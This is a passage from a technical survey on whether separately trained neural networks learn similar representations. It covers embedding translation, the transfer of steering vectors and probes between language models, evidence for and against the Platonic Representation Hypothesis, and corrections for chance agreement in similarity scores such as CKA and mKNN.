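They then trained classifiers on relative representations from one encoder (the part of a network that produces representations) and used them with another encoder without further training. A classifier of English product reviews had an F1 score of 90 with its own encoder. With translated reviews as anchors, it scored 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese, compared with 44 to 54 for ordinary representations. On ImageNet, classifiers scored 73 to 82 with their own encoders and 31 to 62 with others, while ordinary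 representations scored below 0.1 between two encoders of equal width. Much of the structure therefore carries over between architectures, but a good deal is lost.

This avoids the risk that a flexible map creates the agreement. However, the classifier must be trained on relative representations from the start, so the method can't join the halves of two ordinary networks as they are. It also needs matching anchors, meaning that both networks are given the same inputs or translations of them.

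### Translating embeddings without paired examples

An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated vectors from one such model into the space of another without using any examples of the same text embedded by both. This can work if the two sets of vectors have the same shape, and that shape is irregular enough that they line up in only one way, as two outlines of the same coastline do.

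Their method, vec2vec, trains on vectors from a million text passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. An input adapter for each model leads into a shared network, and an output adapter for each model leads out of it. Sending a vector in through one model's adapter and out through the other's translates it. Call the two translations F₁ (from the first space to the second) and F₂ (back again). Training combines four losses:

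- **Adversarial loss:** separate networks learn to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The same applies to the two models' vectors inside the shared space.
- **Reconstruction loss:** a vector that enters and leaves through the same model's adapters should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency:** translating there and back should return the original, so the loss includes ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
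- **Vector space preservation:** inner products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

A translation could satisfy the adversarial loss by producing realistic vectors for the wrong texts. For one pair of models, leaving out cycle consistency, vector space preservation or the adversarial loss in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

Accuracy here is the share of translated vectors that are closer to the target model's vector for the same text than to its vectors for the other texts in a held-out batch. The batches contained 8,192 texts, except for the tweets, which numbered 800. The models were GTR, built on the T5 language model; GTE, E5 and Stella, built on BERT; Granite, built on RoBERTa; and CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text. The training passages came from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from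 Wikipedia.

| Translation | Test texts | vec2vec | No translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between BERT-based models | Natural Questions | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Between different base models | Natural Questions | 82–100% | 0% |
| Between different base models | Tweets | 53–100% | 0% |
| Between different base models | Medical records | 1–60% | 0% |
| From text-only models into CLIP | Natural Questions | 0–35% | Not applicable |
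| From CLIP into text-only models | Natural Questions | 0–72% | Not applicable |

The first row is no evidence for the method, because vectors from the BERT-based models already match without translation. On medical records, translating from GTE to E5 lowered accuracy from 98% to 54%. The second row is impressive because standard matching algorithms scored about 0% on those model pairs, even though they received vectors for the same texts from both models and only had to match them.

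Average cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a translation succeeded. For translations from Granite to GTE, it was 0.85 on medical records, where only 8% of vectors matched, and 0.87 on Natural Questions, where 95% did.

Training is also unreliable, especially between unrelated models. Only 3 of 15 runs with different seeds reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the data, compared with 14 of 15 between related models. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, so anyone without matching texts would need another way to recognise a good run. Increasing the number of GTE vectors from 10,000 to 50,000 raised the accuracy of translation into GTR from about 1% to 81%.

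The translator is nonlinear and flexible, but this is less of a concern than in stitching because it has no pairs to memorise and no labels to learn from. To match thousands of unseen texts, it has to use structure that the two spaces already share. Jha and colleagues take the result as support for a strong form of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, restricted to models with the same objective and the same kind of data. The weak results for CLIP suggest that the restriction matters.

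A linear map is a stricter test. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) replaces the adversarial training with linear maps. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, apply it to brain scans and allow only rotations and reflections, which cannot distort distances. Their procedure is:

1. Group each person's response vectors into clusters.
2. Match the clusters between two people by comparing the similarities among them.
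3. Use the matched clusters to guess which vectors correspond, and solve the Procrustes problem for those guesses.
4. Apply the rotation, find new nearest neighbors, and repeat.

Eight people had each viewed thousands of photographs, and the rotations were fitted using only photographs that were unique to each person. On 515 held-out photographs that all eight had seen, the translated vector's nearest neighbor was the right photograph 78% of the time on average, against 0.2% by chance. Fitting the rotation to known pairs raised this to 88%. Results depended on the random start here too, but Marcos-Manchón and colleagues chose among ten candidate rotations for each pair of people by checking that translations through a third person agreed with direct ones. This check requires no known pairs of photographs.

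### Moving directions between language models

Steering changes a language model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations. A common choice of vector is the average activation on texts with some property, such as truthfulness, minus the average on texts without it. An affine map from model A's activations to model B's, h_B ≈ Mh_A + b, turns a steering vector δ for A into Mδ for B. The constant b cancels because δ is a difference between activations.

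Several results suggest that this works within a model family:

- *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a linear map between the vectors that two models use to score possible next tokens. Steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters affected the 8-billion-parameter model much as its own did in most cases.
- *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) learns an affine map between hidden states to carry steering vectors from small models to large ones.
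- *VERS* (2026) moved a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters into larger Qwen3 models. It shortened their reasoning and reduced expressions of doubt at every size tested, up to 235 billion, with the steering strength tuned separately for each model.

Steering may need only one direction to carry over between models. *VERS* also reused a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 63% of the variance on the small model, but only 33% to 39% on two larger models connected to it by affine maps.

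Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared steering with probing in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A probe is a direction w that detects a property through the score w·h, where h is the model's activation vector. To use model A's probe on model B, one maps B's activations to A with a matrix N, which is equivalent to using the direction Nᵀw on B's activations directly. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) follows the same two rules but trains the maps from A to B and from B to A together so that they undo each other.

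Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment, but fitted their maps on neutral text with no labels for either property. The maps therefore couldn't learn these properties from labelled examples, as a stitching map trained on g's task could. They also compared steering vectors at strengths that disturbed each model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that a vector could not appear more effective just because it was applied more strongly.

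Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance. Within each model, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment differed from the one that best changed the model's behavior. A probe that transfers well therefore shows that both models encode the property in a readable form, but not that the property affects their outputs in the same way.

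## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its evidence

Most of the comparisons so far were between networks that take the same kind of input. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued more broadly that networks with different objectives and different data, including different kinds of data (modalities) such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects. A photograph of an apple and the word "apple" are like two shadows of the same fruit, so networks that model either kind of data well enough should end up with much the same representation.

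The hypothesis combines three claims:

- separately trained networks have similar representations;
- the similarity grows as networks become more capable;
- the representation they are approaching is a statistical model of the world behind the data.

Scores above chance would support the claim of similarity, and higher scores for better networks would support the claim of growth. The claim about reality needs more evidence because, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, models trained on the same data could become more alike just by learning the same quirks of that data. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence, and convergence between image models and text models is better still. Huh and colleagues also support the claim about reality with a derivation for an idealised world.

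### Comparing 78 vision models

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. To measure each model's capability, they trained linear classifiers on its representations for 19 image classification tasks. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks they solved and calculated the average mKNN within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 scene photographs from Places-365.

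The models that solved more tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker models were. However, 60 of the 78 models were ResNets trained on dozens of image collections, many synthetic. The other 18 were an untrained ResNet and 17 vision transformers, some very large. Capability and training data therefore probably varied together, and some of the weak models may have differed because their training images had so little in common.

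### How to compare a text model with an image model

A language model can't take a photograph as input, and its activations share no units with a vision model's. The comparison therefore uses images with matching captions. The vision model receives the images, the language model receives the captions, and mKNN treats each image and its caption as the same input.

For example, suppose we have four captioned photographs, one each of a lemon, a lime, a tennis ball and a tennis racket. With k = 1, the vision model might place the ball nearest to the lemon because both are round and yellow, while the language model places "tennis ball" nearest to "tennis racket". If each of the other three items has the same nearest neighbour in both models, mKNN is 0.75. The calculation never compares a picture directly with a caption.

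Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10. They averaged each language model's activations over all the tokens in a caption, because the last token alone showed no strong alignment. They also compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

### Better language models align more with vision models

The language models, of which there were 11 according to Quanta Magazine, came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were transformers of various sizes, trained in different ways, such as classifying images, filling in hidden parts of them, or matching them to captions. Huh and colleagues measured language ability in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of ordinary web text. Counting bytes rather than tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently.

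Alignment between vision and language models rose roughly linearly with language ability, and better vision models also aligned more. CLIP, which learns from matching images and captions, aligned more closely with language models than the models trained only on images did, but its alignment fell after further training to classify images.

Alignment also tracked performance on two language benchmarks. It rose linearly with scores on Hellaswag, which tests common sense. Scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, stayed low among poorly aligned models and then climbed steeply as alignment increased. Larger models tend to do better on all these measures, so the correlations don't show that alignment itself improves performance. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* also describes how similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models are not learning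 the same structure.

In another experiment, Huh and colleagues took long, detailed descriptions of images and had a language model summarise the descriptions at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher alignment. This fits their view that a caption's representation can match an image's only as far as the caption contains the same information.

### The limits Huh and colleagues acknowledge

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only about 0.16 out of 1, so an image and its caption shared, on average, about 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for one pair of layers, and somewhat more for the best of many pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

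Some information exists in only one modality. Words may never fully convey what it's like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which alignment rises only to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and by the capacity of each model.

The argument also applies only to systems that have to do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may gain little from a common representation, and each may work better with special-purpose shortcuts. Huh and colleagues had not yet seen the same level of convergence in robotics.

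Finally, developers may cause some of the similarity. Many want systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Models could then converge because people build them alike, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Comparing image models with language models doesn't rule this out, since both commonly use the transformer architecture.

Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher who advised three of the four authors, thinks the hypothesis is wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions contain very similar information by design, whereas most data have features that are hard to translate. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, finds cases of convergence more compelling than cases where it may be absent, because common features explain more than differences do. This preference is a reasonable way to choose what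 to study, but a claim about a general trend also has to account for the exceptions.

### Newer models and cleaner captions

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 21 language models, including newer families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. On the Wikipedia set, the highest score in the layer-by-layer comparison was 0.143, between late layers of the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B. The final layers never gave the best match. The shared part was also small, since reducing the representations to about 100 dimensions (from 1,536–5,120 in the language models) preserved most of the alignment.

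Caption quality made a large difference to the scores. Efros considers the Wikipedia captions unusually close to their images, but Herbst and colleagues describe them as short and noisy. On COCO and DOCCI, two collections whose captions people wrote to describe the pictures, scores between vision models and text embedding models exceeded 0.3. These scores were higher than those of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text. CLIP and SigLIP 2 can score lower despite this training because it rewards placing an image near its own caption, while mKNN measures whether images and captions have the same neighbours.

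Efros's objection still applies to these scores, perhaps more strongly than to the originals. A caption written to describe a picture leaves out whatever its author couldn't or didn't put into words, so a high score shows agreement mainly about what people can describe.

The upward trend also depended on the captions. *Back into Plato's Cave* had reported that it did not extend to newer language models. Herbst and colleagues found that alignment correlated with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on DOCCI. Shortening the DOCCI captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so length alone doesn't explain the trend. But with 21 models, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 is only weak evidence that cleaner captions matter. Alignment also correlated with performance on ARC, a set of science questions, but not significantly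 with GSM8K, in contrast to the 2024 result. Herbst and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning has less to do with the knowledge that images and text share.

Size is not the only way to raise alignment. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, tested language models with up to 72 billion parameters on the Wikipedia set, and the best scored 0.154. A text encoder with only 109 million parameters scored 0.184. Instead of predicting the next word, it had learned to give similar representations to different texts about the same image. (They also prove a version of the hypothesis under idealised assumptions.)

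An image captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each image, so the encoder's training data already contained information from vision. But the method also beat next-word prediction when both used only the captions in Flickr30k, a much smaller collection. Compared with an image model trained from scratch, the method scored 0.062 and next-word prediction scored 0.042.

### Video

*Dynamic Reflections* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to video with 121 vision and language models. It used 1,024 clips of about ten seconds, each with ten captions by different people. With one frame and one caption, the best score was about 0.21. Averaging an image model's representations over eight frames raised it to 0.22, and a model trained on video did better still. Using all ten captions instead of one improved scores by 60% on average. With both ten captions and many frames, some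 pairs came close to 0.4.

Zhu and colleagues offer this as a partial answer to the question of what 0.16 means. In their view, the original scores were low largely because one image and one short caption give the models too little to work with. They fitted the formula

score = S − (a/f^α + b/c^β),

where f is the number of frames, c is the number of captions, and the other letters are constants fitted to each pair of models. S is the score that unlimited frames and captions would give. It is 0.37 for the image model DINOv2 and 0.41 for the best video model. For DINOv2, having only one caption costs 0.13 and having only one frame costs 0.05, so the text is the main bottleneck. But even with unlimited data, the formula predicts that about six in ten neighbours would still differ.

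| Comparison | Test data | mKNN, k = 10 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and vision models | Wikipedia | up to 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| Newer language and vision models | Wikipedia | up to 0.14 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Text embedding and vision models | COCO, DOCCI | above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Language and video models | Many frames, ten captions | close to 0.4 | Zhu and colleagues |
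| Two language models | Wikipedia | about 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision models | Wikipedia | up to 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |

The last two rows are a more realistic standard than 1, since even two models of the same modality share only a little over half of their neighbours.

Models can also score high and still differ in ways that matter. Zhu and colleagues tested short animations in which one colored shape appears before or after another. For the language models, a sentence's nearest neighbour tended to be the one with the same words in the opposite order, which describes the reverse sequence of events. The models' neighbours therefore depended more on what was in a scene than on the order of events.

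### Galaxies and atoms

Astronomy offers an independent check on the claim about reality because astronomers have already measured physical properties of the galaxies in their images. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues reported that alignment generally increased with model size, and they took this as support for convergence. In an expanded version of the paper, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models and reached a more qualified conclusion. They had predicted that similarity would rise with size, both between neighbouring models in a family and between one model's representations of the same galaxies from two instruments' data.

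Similarity rose in 60 of 96 such steps (p = 0.02). The main exception was DINOv3, where it rose in only 9 of 27. Leaving out DINOv3 gives 51 of 69, but the researchers made that exclusion after seeing the result. The test also treats the steps as independent, although many involve the same models, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

The exception was the smaller DINOv3 models, which had learned to imitate one large model. The larger they were, the closer their representations were to that model's and the further from those of the other families. What a network learns to imitate can therefore affect its representations more than its size does.

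Borrell and colleagues also used linear readouts to predict each galaxy's redshift (an indicator of distance), stellar mass and rate of star formation relative to its mass. Larger models predicted these properties better, and models that predicted them better had more similar sets of neighbouring galaxies, though CKA showed almost no such trend. The link between prediction and similarity held even when models of galaxy images were compared with a model trained on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Removing the directions that encode the three properties lowered similarity in all 21 pairs tested, while removing random directions did not. This suggests that at least some of what these models share is information about real physical quantities.

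But the representations also reflect how telescopes sample the sky. Across the models, the directions for mass and redshift were related, which Borrell and colleagues attribute mainly to selection, since only bright and therefore massive galaxies are visible at great distances. A statistical model of the data includes this relationship even though it is largely a product of observation, so models can converge on such a bias as readily as on the physics.

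Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes how researchers used anchor inputs, as Moschella and colleagues had done, to map seven models of the forces between atoms into one space. The models organised atomic environments in very similar ways despite differences in design and data. This is less surprising than agreement between image and text models, because all seven were built for the same task.

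### From representations to outputs

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether models also converge in how their representations affect their outputs. For each word t, they calculated

v = Jᵀu,

where u contains the output weights for t, and J is the average derivative of the network's final state with respect to its state at an earlier layer. The vector v is the direction at that layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce t. Two models are alike in this respect if the vectors for many words form the same shape.

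Across 23 language models from five families, the average CKA between these sets of vectors rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words. Much of this agreement was already present in the output weights, which scored 0.64 on their own. Similarity increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, so in these results the claim that similarity grows with scale holds only for small models.

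A rotation fitted on 6,000 words could transfer the vectors for other words from one language model to another, keeping 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers that had never received text. Adding the rotated vector for a word raised the score of the matching class above almost all others, even for classes not used to fit the rotation. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled images, so people had already sorted their training data into named categories.

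## Correcting similarity scores for chance agreement

Much of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that better language models score higher on similarity to vision models. Better models also tend to be wider and deeper. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that width and depth can each raise the similarity score between networks that have nothing in common. Part of the trend may therefore come from how researchers measure similarity.

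### Why unrelated layers score above zero

A score's chance baseline is its average when the inputs are re-paired at random. For images and captions, you would shuffle the captions so that a photograph of a lemon is paired with the caption of some other picture, recompute the score, and average over many shuffles.

The baseline of mKNN is easy to work out. Shuffling makes an input's k neighbours in one network a random choice from the other m − 1 inputs. Each of them then has a probability of k/(m − 1) of also being among its k neighbours in the other network, so

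expected mKNN = k/(m − 1).

Huh and colleagues compared k = 10 nearest neighbors across m = 1,024 inputs, which gives an expected mutual nearest-neighbor score of about 0.01 by chance. This chance score does not depend on the width of the layers.

Linear CKA takes one more step. The entries in each row of a centered Gram matrix add up to zero. Averaged over all shuffles, the matrix L therefore has tr(L)/m in every diagonal position and −tr(L)/(m(m − 1)) everywhere else. Multiplying this entry by entry with K and adding up the products gives tr(K)tr(L)/(m − 1). Shuffling doesn't change the denominator of CKA, so

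expected CKA = √(D_X D_Y) / (m − 1),

where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is a layer's effective number of dimensions, as in Davari and colleagues' theorem. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give both baselines and point out that the one for CKA has long been known in statistics. Two layers with 200 effective dimensions each score about 0.20 by chance on 1,024 inputs, which is 20 times the baseline for mKNN.

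The effect is extreme with very few inputs. The four-input layers X and Z from the section on similarity scores have effective dimensions of 1.47 and 1.08, so their chance baseline is √(1.47 × 1.08)/3, or about 0.42. Their CKA of 0.28 is lower than the average from random re-pairing.

The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which contains each input's inner product with itself. These entries are positive in both networks, however you pair the inputs. As a layer gains independent units, the inner products between different inputs become small relative to the diagonal, so any two such layers have nearly the same Gram matrix apart from its scale.

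Width also inflates the score when two layers do have something in common. Suppose half of the variance in each layer comes from a shared random signal and the rest is independent noise. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA would be 0.25. Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured score approaches 1 as the number of units grows while the number of inputs stays fixed.

They describe the bias in terms of the ratio of units to inputs, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 in the models they tested. That ratio is a rough guide, because the units in a real layer are correlated, so the layer's effective dimension can be far below its width.

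Procrustes similarity also has a baseline that rises with width. PWCCA's baseline approaches the maximum score once a layer has about as many units as there are inputs. RSA's baseline stays near zero because correlating two lists of distances first subtracts each list's average.

### Searching many layers for the best match

Huh and colleagues reported the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the highest of many chance scores is above their average. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for two ten-layer models, which have 100 pairs of layers, and about 3.2 for two 32-layer models, which have 1,024.

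Layers in the same network resemble one another, so the scores aren't independent. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum chance score still exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs and σ describes the spread of the chance scores.

With many inputs, σ is small. For a version of CKA whose baseline is zero, Shi and colleagues give a standard deviation of √(2/(m(m − 3))) under shuffling, which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. Even 3.2 standard deviations would add less than 0.005. A more serious problem with ordinary CKA is that its baseline differs between layers. Taking the maximum over layers tends to select those with a high baseline, and a deeper model has more layers that might have one.

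### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any similarity score:

1. Choose a significance level α, usually 0.05.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network and recompute the score. Repeat this K times, with K at least 200.
3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with the observed score s, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
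4. Rescale the observed score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

For example, an observed score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.22 gives 0.08/0.78, or about 0.10. An observed score of 0.20 with the same threshold gives 0.

If the reported score is a maximum over layers, step 2 has to repeat the whole search over layers for each shuffle. Each shuffle applies to all the layers of a network at once, and the maximum after that shuffle counts as one shuffled score. Calibrating every pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because in simulations with unrelated random layers, the resulting maximum still rose with the number of layers.

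If the two networks are unrelated, the probability of a calibrated score above zero is at most α. This guarantee is exact because the observed pairing is then just one more random pairing, so its score is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list. It assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, so if the test set contains groups of related inputs, such as several frames from each video, the shuffles have to preserve the groups.

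Shuffling sets the zero point at no relationship of any kind, so even two untrained networks could score above zero if each happened to give bright photographs similar representations. Only a comparison with untrained networks can show how much of a calibrated score is due to training.

### Debiased CKA

For CKA, there is also a correction that needs no shuffling. Since the bias comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, one can set them to zero and adjust the formula to compensate. Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let 1 stand for a column of ones. The numerator of CKA becomes

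S(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((m − 1)(m − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1)/(m − 2)] / (m(m − 3)),

and debiased CKA is S(K, L)/√(S(K, K) S(L, L)). The last two terms in the brackets do the work of centering. Random re-pairing gives an average of exactly zero, and the score can be negative. For X and Z it is −0.24, which reflects the fact that their ordinary CKA is below its chance baseline.

Kornblith and colleagues added this version to their paper on CKA, but many later studies kept using the original. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how much difference it can make. They compared a table of random numbers with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. An approximation they cite puts the chance score at

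√(p₁/(p₁ + m + 1) × p₂/(p₂ + m + 1)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of columns. Under this formula, CKA rises from about 0.07 for the narrowest table to 0.71 for the widest, and it approaches 1 if both tables become very wide. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings from people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer whether or not they shuffled the recordings. Brain scans (fMRI) scored only slightly higher in the correct order than when shuffled, and magnetic recordings (MEG) scored the same either way. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled data. With the recordings in the correct order, it was slightly positive for fMRI but not for MEG. Without the shuffled control, a reader could easily have taken the rising scores as evidence that later layers resemble the brain more.

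In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, calibrated CKA and debiased CKA closely agreed. But shuffling also works for scores with no known correction, such as Procrustes similarity, and for a maximum over layers.

### Testing the Platonic trend again

Gröger and colleagues next repeated the comparison between vision and language models, using 12 language models, 17 vision models and 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each of the 204 pairs, they took the highest score over all layers. They measured how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' ranking by ability, before and after calibration.

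| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The Procrustes figures cover only the 48 pairs that include the vision model DINOv2, because recomputing this score for every shuffle takes a lot of computation.

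mKNN hardly changes because its threshold is low and almost the same for every pair of models. Huh and colleagues' best score of 0.16, for example, would become about 0.15. CKA and Procrustes similarity lose about half of their correlation or more. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent growth in these scores came largely from width and depth.

A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, though, and it measures how consistently the scores rise, not how steeply. Similarity in overall geometry also remained, with both CKA and mKNN above chance for all 204 pairs (p < 0.05). There is little doubt that some similarity of this kind exists, but the retest calls into question whether it grows with ability.

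Comparisons between language models and video models gave a similar result. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with the language models' ability. Calibrated mKNN increased with this ability for the two larger video models but not for the smaller ones, which may have been too weak to align more closely with better language models.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis: as networks become more capable, their representations increasingly have the same inputs as close neighbours, even if the networks' data, objectives and modalities differ. The hypothesis doesn't cover exact distances, because a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between very close inputs showed no alignment above chance. It is named after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things in his *Categories*.

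The new hypothesis is a weaker form of the old one. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on distances. So Gröger and colleagues present it as a refinement, and report little evidence for global convergence without claiming to have disproved it.

### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating the maximum similarity over layers can itself remove a trend. After each shuffle, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the highest chance baseline. The threshold therefore depends on the largest baseline anywhere in the two networks, even if other layers match best.

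Suppose a small language model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.30 and its largest baseline is 0.15, while a bigger language model has a best CKA of 0.36 and a largest baseline of 0.28. If the thresholds equal the largest baselines, the calibrated scores are 0.18 and 0.11, so the bigger model appears less similar to the vision model. But the bigger model's best-matching layers might have a baseline of only 0.10. Their CKA would then exceed chance by 0.26, and the model's calibrated score would be low because of a different layer's high baseline.

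Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, comparing each model with the same 17 vision models. For each family, they measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models. These correlations are not directly comparable with those in the previous table, which cover all the language models at once and use ability instead of size.

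| Language models | Parameters | CKA trend before calibration | CKA trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold followed the largest baseline, which Shi and colleagues could predict from each model's representations alone. Calibration removed or reversed the trend in families where this baseline grew at least as fast as raw CKA. Shi and colleagues had expected Pythia to lose some of its trend too, but its raw CKA grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters, while its threshold grew by only 0.006.

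The calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in every family when they fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

This is a good reason to distrust the calibrated maximum, but it doesn't make the raw maximum reliable. If the chance baseline grows as fast as the score, a rising score is poor evidence that networks are becoming more alike. The explanation is also incomplete. Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers on LLaMA-1 before taking the maximum, which should prevent one layer's baseline from affecting another's score. They had predicted that the trend would keep its sign, but it fell to −0.88.

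The LLaMA-1 result also rests on only three model sizes. Three scores have six possible orders, so a perfect rise and a perfect fall each have a one-in-six probability of occurring by chance. No trend in LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA can be statistically significant on so little data. Width, depth and total size increase together in these families, so their effects are hard to separate.

### A distance that can be estimated without bias

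Debiased CKA is still not completely free of bias. With a fixed set of units, S(K, L), S(K, K) and S(L, L) are each correct on average, but S(K, L)/√(S(K, K) S(L, L)) generally isn't. If the units are themselves a random sample, S(K, K) and S(L, L) also come out too high on average. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance. They study a related quantity that avoids division:

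CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩.

Here K and L are centered Gram matrices, each divided by its layer's number of units, and the angle brackets denote the average product of corresponding entries. The centered kernel distance (CKD) is zero when the two matrices are identical. Leaving out every product that repeats an input or a unit gives an unbiased estimate of the squared CKD, because those products push the ordinary estimate upward.

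Xiong and colleagues treat both the inputs and the units as random samples from larger populations. With M inputs and with N_X and N_Y units, let ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y. They show that the variance of the estimate is at most

C(CKD² × ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the activations can be. The number of dimensions in which the inputs vary does not appear in ε, so complicated inputs such as photographs don't by themselves require an enormous test set.

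The bound also shows how to divide a limited number of measurements between units and inputs. Recording 1,000 units from each network on 1,000 inputs gives ε = 0.003, while recording 100 units from each on 10,000 inputs takes the same number of measurements but gives ε = 0.020. This choice matters most for neuroscientists, who can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region, whereas researchers studying an artificial network can usually read every unit.

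CKD depends on the scale of the activations, which limits its use for comparing models of different sizes. If you double every activation in X, the CKA between the original and the doubled copy is 1, but the distance calculated directly from their Gram matrices is about 6.2. A trend in CKD could therefore reflect only larger activations. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and do not claim that CKD is a better measure overall. They tested it on random networks, image classifiers and recordings from monkeys, so its behavior on the vision and language models in this dispute is unknown.

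### Does overall similarity grow with model size?

The results for debiased CKA conflict. Its baseline is zero for every pair of layers and its chance scores vary very little, so calibration should subtract almost the same small amount from every pair of models and leave a correlation nearly unchanged. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the correlation by 0.06 or less in each family. In the retest by Gröger and colleagues, however, calibration lowered it from 0.65 to −0.01. The retest measured ability across all families instead of size within one, which may explain why the trends differ before calibration, but not why calibration would have such a large effect.

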